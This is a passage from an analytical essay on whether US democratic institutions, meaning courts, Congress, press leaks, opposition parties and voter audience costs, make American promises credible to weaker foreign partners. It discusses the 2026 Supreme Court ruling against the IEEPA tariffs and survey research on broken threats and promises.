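In US law, a later statute overrides even a treaty that judges can apply. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in San Francisco, went home for a visit in 1887 with an official certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was sailing back. In 1889 the Supreme Court acknowledged that the new law violated the treaties with China but upheld his exclusion.

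Congress can also keep an agreement out of court from the start. The statute that approved the current trade agreement with Canada and Mexico bars everyone except the United States government from suing under it and gives American law priority wherever the two conflict. As a result, when Trump imposed emergency tariffs on both countries in 2025, challengers could not invoke the agreement, which he had signed, in American courts.

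### Finding a plaintiff

A wronged foreign government usually cannot sue the United States in American courts, because a government is immune from suit unless it has consented. In 1999 Germany asked the Supreme Court to halt Arizona's execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whose right to consular help Arizona had ignored. The Court refused, partly because the United States had apparently not waived its immunity and partly because Germany had applied so late. Arizona executed him the same day. Congress allows many claims for money against the government in the Court of Federal Claims, but it has barred that court from hearing claims that depend on a treaty with a foreign nation.

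Foreign courts are sometimes more open than American ones, as the European Union's top court has been in cases about American surveillance, but they cannot give orders to the US government. In American courts, a foreign partner has to rely on someone else to bring the case.

In *Goldwater v. Carter*, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan. Carter had given the required year's notice as part of his decision to recognise the government in Beijing. The members argued that he needed the approval of the Senate or of Congress as a whole. A district judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed the ruling. In December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument.

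The justices disagreed about why. Four thought the dispute was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Justice Lewis Powell thought judges could decide such a dispute, but only once Congress as a body had confronted the president, and the Senate had never taken a final vote on a resolution opposing him. Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled on the merits, in Carter's favor. The treaty with Taiwan ended on schedule. Lower courts have treated the case as a reason to stay out of later disputes. When 32 members of the House challenged George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a district judge dismissed their suit in 2002 because they lacked standing and he considered the question political.

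Powell's reasoning gives some hope to NATO's defenders, because Congress has now legislated against unilateral withdrawal. The Supreme Court also narrowed the political question doctrine in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports, and the State Department refused. The Court held that judges could decide whether such a statute was constitutional, even though it touched on diplomacy. Three years later, in the same family's case, the Court struck the statute down as an intrusion on the president's power to recognise foreign states. A court willing to hear a case about leaving NATO might likewise decide it for the president.

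### A year of unlawful tariffs

The best recent evidence that American courts can protect foreigners is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act allows a president to block, regulate or prohibit imports after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents had used it for sanctions for almost half a century, but never for tariffs, which it does not specifically authorise (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

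In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over illegal drugs and ordered tariffs of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods. In April he declared another over trade deficits and imposed tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of them. He raised one of the tariffs on China from 34 to 84 per cent within a week and to 125 per cent the next day, which brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. The April tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements.

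Five small businesses and twelve American states sued in the Court of International Trade, a federal court for customs disputes. That court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, and an appeals court agreed in August by seven votes to four. The government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeals because the courts suspended their orders. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The ruling came 384 days after the first tariff order and almost nine months after the trade court's decision. This was fast by the courts' own standards, since the Supreme Court had expedited the case.

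Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Congress has always used plain words and set limits when delegating that power to presidents. He found no statute in which the power to "regulate" something included the power to tax it. In a part of the opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined, he added that under the government's reading, a president could start the tariffs by declaring an emergency, and Congress could stop him only with a majority large enough to override his veto.

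The judgment reversed that position. A president who wants to tax imports without limit must now get a law through Congress first, and if Congress does nothing, he can't impose the tax. This makes Congress a real veto point from a trading partner's perspective.

The same three justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of vast economic importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The three other justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough. In dissent, Brett Kavanaugh counted six justices, including himself, who would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. A partner therefore cannot assume that the doctrine would stop a future president who claims a new power over foreigners under an old statute. The majority's reasons apply most directly to taxes, and Roberts expressly declined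 to say how far the power to regulate imports otherwise extends. IEEPA still lets a president prohibit imports, so he may be able to ban a partner's goods under the act even though he cannot tax them.

### What the partners gained

The government stopped collecting the IEEPA tariffs within four days. It owed the money already collected, about $166 billion, to the American side of the transaction, because importers pay tariffs. It had paid back $81 billion by July 2026. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied! This Week in International Trade (November 2, 2026)* (2026) reports that by 23 October the customs service had validated claims covering $137.9 billion in potential and certified refunds. A Canadian or Japanese exporter that had cut its prices to keep its American customers had no claim to this money unless it was itself the importer, and foreign governments had no claim at all.

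Even the importers had to fight for their refunds. The Supreme Court had left repayment to the lower courts. When Judge Richard Eaton of the trade court ordered refunds in March, the customs service replied that it could not process them at once and needed to build a new computer system. It also maintained that it had no authority to reopen final accounts, until Eaton ordered it to do so in about 3,700 pending cases (Mondaq, *Tariff Recovery Litigation*). The trade court later certified a class action for everyone who had paid. In November the government was arguing that the court had no power to order refunds for all importers (Moroses 2026, *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*). The executive obeyed slowly and contested the scope of each order.

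Trump announced replacement tariffs on the day of the ruling. The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) describes the statutes available to him, each with conditions he had avoided by using IEEPA.

| Statute | What it requires | Limit | Use after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 122, Trade Act of 1974 | Large and serious balance-of-payments deficits | 15 per cent for 150 days, unless Congress extends it | 10 per cent worldwide, February to July 2026 |
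| Section 301, Trade Act of 1974 | An investigation that finds an unfair foreign practice | No fixed rate | 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 economies from July; 25 per cent on many Brazilian goods |
| Section 338, Tariff Act of 1930 | Discrimination against American commerce | 50 per cent | 50 per cent on listed Canadian goods |
| Section 232, Trade Expansion Act of 1962 | A finding that the imports threaten national security | No fixed rate | Earlier tariffs on steel, aluminium and other goods stayed in force |

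The Section 122 tariff shows how a short-lived measure can expire before the courts stop it. The trade court held it unlawful on 7 May, 72 days after it took effect, but protected only the plaintiffs. The appeals court suspended that decision, saying it "may be incorrect", and the tariff ran its full 150 days. In December, *Cos. Push To Secure Universal Temporary Tariffs Refunds* (McLoone, 2026) reported that two businesses were still trying to sue on behalf of all the importers who had paid it. Two other small businesses challenged the Section 301 tariffs on the day they took effect.

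The average American tariff was about 2.5 per cent in January 2025 and an estimated 27 per cent that April. In July 2026, five months after the ruling, it was 12.1 per cent. Part of the fall from the peak came from negotiated reductions rather than the ruling. Kavanaugh had predicted that the decision would not greatly restrict presidents' tariff power, and the 2026 tariffs suggest he was largely right about how many countries a president can impose tariffs on.

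The ruling did change how quickly and how far a president can raise tariffs. The administration opened the Section 301 investigations in March, which gave exporters about four months to prepare for the tariffs that followed. In April 2025, China had less than a week's warning of a 50-percentage-point increase. The extra time lowers L for a partner.

The Court was not asked to rule on the deals that partners had signed under pressure. While the IEEPA tariffs were in force or threatened, Japan, the European Union and others had accepted a reduced tariff in return for investing in the United States or buying more from it. The government told the justices that agreements that relied on the tariffs could be worth $15 trillion, and Kavanaugh warned that the decision would make them uncertain. But the trade lawyer Brendan Collins wrote in *SCOTUS Disarms President Trump In Trade War, Scrapping Tariff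 Authority* (2026) that the administration would use its other powers to salvage the agreements.

The 60 economies whose goods Trump taxed in July included the European Union and together supplied almost all American imports. If a partner had dropped its side of a deal because the original threat was unlawful, Trump could still have made several lawful threats against it. The ruling therefore gave partners an argument for renegotiating, but it could not reverse the concessions they had already made.

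### Protection as a by-product

No foreign government was a party to the tariff case, and none appears in the Court's list of those who filed supporting briefs. The winners were American states and American businesses that had paid the tariffs. The Court protected Congress's power to tax, and it would have reached the same result if every trading partner had welcomed the tariffs. *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026), an essay on the case in The Regulatory Review, argues that domestic law must do more to restrain unilateral tariffs now that international economic law can no longer reliably do so. Domestic law can take on that role only where a breach of an international promise also breaks a domestic rule and injures someone entitled to sue.

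Tariffs meet both conditions unusually well. The importer pays the tariff, the amount is on a customs form, and the importer wants the same outcome as the foreign seller. Contracts and seized property also give a private party something definite to sue over.

Breaking a promise about security rarely gives an American a reason to sue. If a president withdrew troops from an ally or withheld ammunition in a war, no American would owe money as a result. Judges who heard such a case would defer heavily to the executive, and the state-secrets privilege could keep the evidence out of court. Export controls are an intermediate case. An American company that is refused a licence has the same interest as its foreign customer, but Congress has exempted most decisions under its 2018 export-control law from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. American courts therefore give the least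 help to a partner that gave up its own arms in return for protection, even though it has the most to lose.

Domestic litigants do not always win trade cases either. In August the trade court upheld Trump's use of IEEPA to end duty-free treatment of low-value parcels, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. Foreign sellers who had built their businesses on the exemption lost it under the same statute that the Supreme Court had just read narrowly.

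### Independent judges and a president's word

Independent judges may still be worth more to a partner than any president's promise. Trump signed a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, then imposed tariffs on them anyway. Gorsuch and Barrett, two justices he had appointed, voted to strike those tariffs down. He called them disloyal and unpatriotic, but his government stopped collecting the money. Unlike the Stuart kings, he could not remove the judges who had ruled against him.

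But the result was not certain, as seven of the 23 judges who heard the importers' case at its three levels accepted the president's reading of IEEPA. Independent judges also do not necessarily restrain presidents in general. CBS News' *How the Supreme Court ruled on Trump's agenda*, a review of the Court's term, found that the Court's decisions cemented his authority over much of the government while dealing him significant setbacks elsewhere. A president with more control over the executive branch can change policy towards a partner more quickly.

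Independent judges are also independent of the foreign partner's interests. The judges who freed Canadian goods from an unlawful tariff, those who let Texas execute Medellín, and those who turned Chae Chan Ping away all applied domestic law as they understood it. When a statute protects the partner, an independent court is more valuable to it than a president's promise, because the court can enforce the statute against a president who has changed his mind. Without such a statute, the partner often has only the president's promise, and in Medellín's case the Court prevented the president from keeping his promise to Mexico.

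Before it signs an agreement, a partner country can ask Congress to write the promise into a statute that gives private parties a right to sue, and it can favour promises whose breach would cost American firms money. Canada's experience suggests that it should also check which other statutes would let a president do the same harm. Since July 2026, some Canadian exports have faced a 50 per cent tariff under a 1930 law, which is higher than the emergency tariff on Canadian goods that the Supreme Court struck down.

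## What partners can see and whom they can reach

A foreign government can read American newspapers, question officials and lobby Congress, though it cannot vote in American elections and seldom gets a hearing in American courts. This openness might give a weaker partner warning of policy changes, evidence of whether the leading state is keeping its promises, and influence over its decisions. A partner may have one of these without the others. For example, it might learn of a new tariff six months ahead but be unable to stop it, or have many supporters in Congress but not know what the White House is planning.

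As with a notice period, the value of a warning depends on how long the partner needs to recover. In the earlier example, a partner that stood to lose 30 from a broken deal could tolerate a 0.2 risk of betrayal. Suppose it needs five years to rebuild the army it gave up and recovers at an even pace. Six months' warning then cuts the loss by a tenth, to 27, and raises the tolerable risk only to 0.22. If it needed one year, perhaps to find new buyers for its exports, the same warning would halve the loss and raise the tolerable risk to 0.32.

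### Many doors into Washington

Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) make the fullest case for openness in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*. They ask why Western Europe and Japan did not unite against the United States, as realists would expect weaker states to do when power is concentrated. They answer that American dominance is "penetrated". Power in Washington is spread among many people, outsiders can follow most decisions as they take shape, and foreigners as well as Americans can approach the people who make them. Because the process is so transparent, they write, secondary powers "are not subject to surprises".

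Deudney and Ikenberry think allies accept American leadership partly because the United States lacks a central authority able to make foreign policy and carry it out, a lack some realists complain about. They expect that a dominant Japan would meet more resistance, since foreigners find its policy process hard to influence. Japanese companies have had extensive access to policymakers in Washington and have used it to shape trade decisions, while Americans have had no equivalent access in Tokyo. Deudney and Ikenberry see this imbalance as compensation for Japan's subordinate position in the alliance, and therefore as a strength of the American system, even if it looks like a weakness of the American state.

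Japan's experience also counts against the claim about surprises. In July 1971 Richard Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, with almost no notice to Tokyo, which had followed Washington's lead in refusing to recognise the Communist government. A month later he ended the dollar's convertibility into gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, again without consulting his allies. A handful of people had prepared each decision. Deudney and Ikenberry's description fits budgets, laws and trade bills, which pass through committees and hearings that a foreign embassy can follow. It is a poor fit for decisions a president can make alone, which are also the most likely source of a sudden breach.

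A partner that wants to influence a decision usually starts with the officials it deals with every day, such as diplomats and the officers who share a military command with its own. If those officials lose the argument inside the administration, the partner can turn to legislators whose districts sell to it, companies that depend on its market, and reporters. When Trump set out to renegotiate the North American trade agreement in 2017, Canadian ministers and provincial premiers courted American governors, members of Congress and firms with Canadian customers. The agreement survived in revised form, but the United States still imposed tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium in 2018, because a national security statute let the president do so without the approval of the people Canada had courted.

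### When allies changed American decisions

The best evidence that allies can change decisions on security as well as trade comes from Thomas Risse-Kappen's *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995). He studied the Korean War, the test ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 and the Cuban missile crisis, all from years when the United States was far stronger than its allies. He found that the Europeans affected American decisions in all three cases, and that they did so in three ways. They expected Washington to consult them in good time, used pressure from their own voters and parliaments as a bargaining tool, and formed coalitions with like-minded American officials and private groups.

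On his account, consultation helped to confine the Korean War to Korea and keep nuclear weapons out of it, and the British pushed Washington towards a test ban. Bures (1997), in *Cooperation within NATO*, concluded from Korea, the test ban and the Suez crisis that British and French influence depended more on coalitions with Americans than on how united the allies were. A partner may therefore gain more influence from sympathisers in the Pentagon than from the backing of a united bloc.

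The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the hardest test because American leaders believed that national survival was at stake. In *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, Risse writes that John F. Kennedy's advisers decided in the first week not to consult the allies, although Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued for it. In the second week Kennedy spoke to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, almost every day. The British got American forces in Europe exempted from a general alert, and when Kennedy asked about invading Cuba, Macmillan advised strongly against it. Risse concedes that Macmillan may only have strengthened a view Kennedy already held. France and West Germany could also have pressed their views that week but backed the American line.

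The settlement included a promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, gave the Soviet ambassador in private. Turkish diplomats had already hinted to the American and British ambassadors that they might accept such a step after a suitable delay. Neither government told the public. Britain's and Turkey's influence thus depended on confidential contacts between governments, which an open society makes easier but does not guarantee to everyone. Risse puts most weight on a sense of community among democracies, in which American officials counted Berlin almost as one of their own cities. If he is right, a partner outside that community would get much less from the same contacts.

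### The opposition party as a witness

Partners also have to judge whether a government means what it says in public, and any government has reasons to exaggerate its resolve. In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues that an opposition party can help. When a government threatens another state with force, the opposition, which competes for the same voters, publicly supports or opposes the threat. If the war looks costly and unpopular, the opposition gains by objecting, and the other state can see that the threat is weak. If the war looks cheap and popular, the opposition gains by supporting the government and sharing the credit, which confirms that the threat is real. The other state can rely on these signals without trusting the opposition, as long as it understands that the party wants to win elections.

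*Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) tests this argument against the claim that democratic institutions hold leaders back. If war is politically risky for elected leaders, other states should doubt their threats and resist them more often. If open competition exposes bluffs, elected leaders should bluff less, and other states should resist their threats less often.

Schultz used records of military disputes between 1816 and 1980, controlling for the two states' power, whether they shared a border or an alliance, and what the challenger demanded. Targets were less likely to respond with military action when the challenger was a democracy. In a typical dispute between minor powers, the estimated probability of a military response fell from 0.43 to 0.34, about as much as it would if the challenger were a major power instead. The effect was statistically reliable only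 when he left out disputes during the two world wars. Democracies may also choose targets that are likely to give way, a possibility he could rule out only tentatively.

The same reasoning extends to promises. Vandenberg's Republicans could have campaigned against Truman's commitment to Europe, so their support for it gave Europeans reason to think it would probably outlast him. An opposition that attacks an alliance warns partners to expect trouble after the next election. Partners can see this without leaks or special access, usually years before a breach.

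But Schultz's evidence concerns threats, and a leading state may also threaten its own partners. When both American parties favour a tariff on a partner's goods, their agreement makes the threat more credible and makes it harder for the partner to resist. An opposition is also a useful source of information only when it has something to gain from objecting. If taking advantage of foreigners is popular, both parties may keep quiet about it.

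Suez shows how an accurate reading of domestic opposition can still lead to a wrong prediction. After Egypt nationalised the canal in July 1956, the Labour Party opposed the use of force, and Schultz finds evidence that rival governments in cases like this took British dissent as a sign that a threat would be hard to carry out or sustain. Britain attacked anyway, then soon withdrew, mainly under American financial pressure. Ramsay's *Politics at the Water's Edge* reaches a theoretical result similar to Schultz's, that public competition makes an opposition's message believable. But even with believable information about a government's difficulties, a rival cannot be sure what that government will do.

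### Noise

Two of Washington's allies, Britain and France, disastrously misread American intentions during the same crisis, although few foreign governments have ever had better access to American thinking. Their officials were in regular contact with the Americans and knew that President Dwight Eisenhower opposed an attack. But they also heard his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, hint that he might support stronger measures if Egypt refused reasonable terms. According to Risse, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, felt that Dulles had repeatedly misled him, and his government persuaded itself that Washington would back its allies once the fighting started.

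Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, also political scientists, argued in 1999 that openness regularly produces such mistakes. According to *Too Much Information*, a summary of their study in The Wilson Quarterly, they examined seven crises in which neither side wanted war, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Four of them led to war. Transparency often made matters worse, and in one case secrecy seemed to help calm the dispute, but the effect of transparency in 1914 was unclear.

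Before the war of June 1967, Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser could follow Israel's politics in detail. Press reports stressed the most belligerent Israeli statements but also described a public divided over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. There was so much material that he could find support for whatever he already believed. In 1898, when Britain and France quarrelled over the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries printed unauthorised opinions and played down conciliatory ones. Finel and Lord think the crisis might never have begun without this coverage. Secret diplomacy helped to contain the crisis, but it ended only when France accepted a humiliating defeat.

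Seven crises cannot show how often openness does harm, because a dispute that openness defused early would never have become a crisis. Finel and Lord think transparency may be good on balance. Their findings can also be reconciled with Schultz's, because he asks foreign governments to watch only the stance a major party takes in public when votes are at stake, whereas Nasser was reading everything. An ally with a large embassy and decades of practice should be better at telling a party's settled position from one senator's outburst, though Eden had both advantages and still misread Washington.

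### Visible promises and obscure breaches

Partners can also have too little information, as when a government breaks the spirit of a promise in ways that few people can follow. The political scientist Daniel Kono's *Optimal Obfuscation* (2006) compared the trade policies of 75 countries in the 1990s. Democracies had lower tariffs than other states but more barriers such as quotas, and the difference was even larger for obstacles like product standards.

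Kono's explanation is that opponents can attack some trade barriers more easily than others. A rival candidate can tell voters in one sentence that a tariff raises prices by a known percentage, but few voters can judge whether a rule on the chemical content of imported toys protects children or a domestic manufacturer. Politicians who want to help an industry without looking protectionist therefore have reason to cut the tariff and tighten the rule. Electoral competition thus shifts protection toward less visible policies.

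A partner that checks only the headline commitment, such as a tariff cut, may wrongly conclude that the leading state is keeping its word. Foreign exporters will notice that inspectors keep rejecting their goods, but proving that a safety rule is a disguised barrier takes experts and years. Trade agreements can reduce this problem by covering standards as well as tariffs and by requiring governments to publish draft rules for comment. Partners cannot write such clauses for a promise of military defense, and a leading state can let ammunition stocks run down or delay a shipment and give a technical reason.

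### Leaks

Partners learn some things that the leading state did not choose to release. American officials can go to prison for disclosing defence secrets, yet the press regularly prints such secrets. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, counts roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, the main law against such disclosures. Eight of them came under Barack Obama.

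David Pozen, a law professor, interviewed journalists and officials to find out why the law against leaking was rarely enforced. The usual explanation is that investigators struggle to identify leakers and that a trial would reveal more secrets. Pozen thinks another reason is that senior officials benefit from leaking. They plant stories themselves, and many other disclosures are what he calls "pleaks", which are neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised. For example, an assistant secretary might talk to a reporter while the head of the agency knowingly allows it. A serious hunt for leakers would expose these practices too.

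His other reason concerns self-restraint. A president who keeps many secrets needs Congress and the public to trust him with them. If people believe that misconduct will eventually reach the newspapers, they have less reason to fear what they cannot see, and officials have more reason to behave. "A leaky government is, over time, a trustworthy government," Pozen writes. He has the American public in mind, but the reasoning also applies to foreign partners, who may gain even more from leaks because they have fewer other ways of finding out about misconduct.

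In a reply, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) disputes the motive, arguing that legal, technological and political constraints have left the executive unable to stop the leaks. If he is right, partners can expect leaks to continue even under a president who hates them, at least until the constraints loosen. If Pozen is right, leaks depend partly on the tolerance of the people they expose, which a president who no longer cares about looking trustworthy can withdraw.

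Leaks often expose programmes that involve many people and last for years, but they are much less reliable as warnings. The New York Times held its story on the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping for about a year at the government's request before publishing it in December 2005. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed surveillance of allies that had gone on for years. After such a leak, a partner can protect itself against further breaches but cannot recover what it has lost. Leaks can come in time when preparations are large and slow, as when the Times reported on the training of Cuban exiles ten days before they landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But if a president suddenly changes his mind, there may be nobody else who could leak the decision before he announces it.

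Foreign governments also have to work out who is speaking and why, because the answer affects how they should respond. Reporters told Pozen that they often cannot tell how much a source has permission to say. When an American newspaper says that officials are considering troop withdrawals from Europe, the source may be an opponent trying to stop the plan, a supporter testing reactions, or a negotiator hoping to frighten Europeans into spending more on defense.

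Accidental disclosures are easier to interpret because nobody designed them for an audience. In March 2025 The Atlantic published messages from a group chat about air strikes in Yemen, to which the national security adviser had mistakenly added the magazine's editor. European governments could read Vice-President J. D. Vance's complaint about "bailing Europe out again". The messages were good evidence of what senior officials thought of Europe, though they contained no plan to abandon it.

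### Pressure on reporters and their sources

Leaking became riskier after Pozen wrote. ACS (2017), an American Constitution Society brief, described the first Trump administration's signals that it would pursue leaks aggressively. The second Trump administration has targeted reporters' access and records as well as their sources. In February 2025 the White House began keeping Associated Press journalists out of small events because the agency still used the name Gulf of Mexico. In April Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew rules that had largely stopped prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations.

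In October 2025 the Pentagon told reporters that they could lose their passes for soliciting information that officials had not authorised for release, even if it was unclassified. Almost every major news organisation refused the terms, and their reporters handed in their passes. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers while investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents. Lord had warned years earlier that governments might react to transparency by limiting the media's access and becoming more secretive, which could make the benefits of openness short-lived.

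It is hard to measure how many officials have stopped talking as a result, and major leaks continued through 2025. But if fewer officials talk, a partner learns less from the absence of a report, even if the stories that appear are as reliable as before. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the leading state is preparing to break a promise. The press would report a real plan 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report a plan 30 per cent of the time when none existed. A report would raise the partner's estimate to 43 per cent, and the absence of one would lower it to about 3 per cent. If frightened sources cut both reporting rates by two-thirds, to 30 and 10 per cent, a report would still raise the estimate to 43 per cent, but the absence of one would lower it only to about 16 per cent.

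The partner in the earlier example, which can tolerate a 20 per cent risk, would be comfortable at 3 per cent and nervous at 16. A leading state that keeps its promises mostly produces this kind of silence, so a campaign against leaks removes some of the evidence that the state can be trusted.

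## Voters, reputation and the record of democratic promises

The last argument for democratic self-restraint is that a leader has a reason to keep a public commitment if breaking it would lose him support among voters. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, note that this argument implicitly requires a free press, because voters otherwise have no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. Political scientists developed the argument to explain threats of war, and it works less well for a promise to leave a weaker partner alone.

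### Trapped by a threat

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

Suppose a leader would lose 5 units by going to war, and would lose 1 unit by retreating for every week since his first public threat. In the first week he would rather retreat than fight. By the sixth week he would lose 6 by retreating, so he would rather fight, even if he was bluffing at first. His opponent can foresee this and has reason to settle before then. A leader who never meant to fight has reason to retreat early, while he would lose little, so the opponent can also treat his staying in the dispute as some evidence that he is willing to fight.

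If the opponent is a dictator whose loss from retreating grows by only a quarter of a point a week, he can hold out for nineteen weeks and still lose less by withdrawing than by fighting. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down, and that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

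A weaker partner has mixed reasons to welcome this because, like an opposition party's support, it also strengthens threats against the partner itself.

### Why a promise of restraint is different

Backing down from a threat lets a foreign adversary get its way and makes a president's own country look weak, whereas breaking a promise of restraint hurts a foreign partner and may bring his country revenue, jobs or a strategic advantage. Public opinion restrains him from breaking a promise only if he would lose more support among voters who dislike broken promises than he would gain among voters who like what the breach brings. In a typical war scare, backing down can win a president a lot of support from voters relieved to avoid a war. But breaking a promise to a much weaker state may bring gains without any danger of war, and the people it hurts cannot vote in his country's elections.

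In August 1971, Richard Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments, breaking a commitment the United States had made to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He announced the decision on television together with a freeze on wages and prices. The package was popular, and the next year he won 49 of the 50 states. The price freeze probably pleased voters most, but there is little sign that the broken commitment hurt him politically.

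A leader who makes a threat usually has to carry it out or back down within weeks, while still in office. A promise of restraint has to last for decades, so the leader who breaks it will often be a successor who never made it. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 against the nuclear deal with Iran and the Paris climate agreement, so leaving both agreements kept his word to his own voters. Voters who punished inconsistency would have punished him for staying.

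Voters sometimes defend a foreign partner because the breach hurts them too. Polls in 2025 found that most Americans opposed Trump's new tariffs, which raised the prices they paid. Their opposition helps Canada, but it would have helped just as much if Canada had never had a trade agreement.

### What Americans tell survey researchers

Audience costs are hard to observe in historical records because, if leaders avoid bluffs that would hurt them, the largest penalties will almost never appear. Michael Tomz therefore used experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked more than a thousand American adults to judge a president's response to an imaginary invasion of one country by another. Some respondents read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders out and then sent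 no troops. The invasion succeeded in both stories, so only the president's words differed.

The empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and strength and the American interests at stake, and found that empty threats reduced approval across a wide range of conditions. The drop was larger when the president had taken action, such as moving forces, before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active citizens. Of those who disapproved, 72 per cent objected that he had said one thing and done another.

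Sixteen points is a noticeable loss, but a leader would weigh it against the political cost of going to war. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not measure that cost, so his results cannot show whether a president would rather fight than retreat. In the earlier example, an audience cost of 3 would not stop a leader from backing down if the war costs 5.

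Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, addressed restraint more directly. They observed that scholars had hardly studied broken promises, though they had studied broken threats at length. Abraham Lincoln promised in 1861 not to invade the South and Woodrow Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War, but both later sent armies. The researchers reused Tomz's scenario with 2,226 respondents in the summer of 2014 and added a president who says the country will stay out and then intervenes. Some respondents also read that he had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with him.

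| What the president said | What he did | Approval | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The United States will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| The United States will send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |
| The United States will send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |

Comparing presidents who did the same thing isolates the effect of their words. The penalty was 22 points for the broken threat and 12 for the broken promise. When the president had an explanation, the penalty for the broken promise shrank to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the penalty for the broken threat became a 14-point reward. Follow-up questions showed that people punished both kinds of inconsistency largely because they worried that other countries would not believe future American commitments, a concern that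 a weaker partner would want them to have.

The penalty is nevertheless a weak guarantee. A president who breaks a promise to a partner will nearly always claim that circumstances have changed, and a foreign government cannot stop him. The respondents, recruited online, were also younger and more educated than the population. And the promise in the experiment kept American soldiers out of someone else's war. Breaking it meant helping the victim of an invasion at American expense, which is very different from exploiting an ally for American profit. The researchers suggest that many people may have understood the promise to stay out as temporary. Voters could also see a promise of restraint as temporary when the partner believes it is permanent.

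*Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) argues that the disapproval Tomz measured combines two reactions. Some people dislike a president who does not follow through, while others dislike him for threatening war in the first place, which the paper calls a belligerence cost. If, say, 6 of the 16 points came from people who disliked the threat itself, only 10 would measure disapproval of inconsistency. After separating the two reactions in an experiment, the paper concludes that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about consistency and that the balance varies considerably with a leader's constituency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) adds perceived incompetence as another source of disapproval that the usual survey scenarios fail to separate.

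A belligerence cost, the public disapproval a president faces for threatening force, should reassure weaker partners more than the traditional cost of breaking a promise. It applies whether or not the president has promised anything, and his successor faces it too. But a president whose supporters like confrontation has little to fear from it, and it covers military threats, whereas much of the pressure a leading state puts on its friends is economic.

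The best evidence on economic promises comes from *Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin 2012), which tested whether an audience cares more about consistency or about the policy itself. Chaudoin asked respondents about American trade policy and told some of them that a new trade restriction would break an international agreement. People with strong views on trade judged the president mainly by whether he had done what they wanted, and news of the broken agreement mainly affected those without strong views. A partner state cannot expect much from this second group to punish a broken promise, because the voters who care most about an issue are usually the ones who organise, donate and vote on it.

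### Doubts from real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for cases in which audience costs had mattered and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to trap them, because they wanted room to manoeuvre. Publics cared more about a policy's results than about whether it matched earlier statements, and their concern for national honour did not depend on an explicit threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to understand the mechanism. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public already favoured a hard line. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that preferred peace punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

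Some of this criticism also applies to promises. Snyder and Borghard note that leaders who want to retreat from a threat can say that the opponent's action was not quite the kind they had warned about, or that some smaller step has fulfilled the threat. A government that wants to break a promise can make the same excuses, which make the contradiction harder for voters to see and punish. For example, the government can say that a tariff protects national security and so falls outside the trade agreement, or that sending blankets satisfies its NATO duty to take such action as it "deems necessary".

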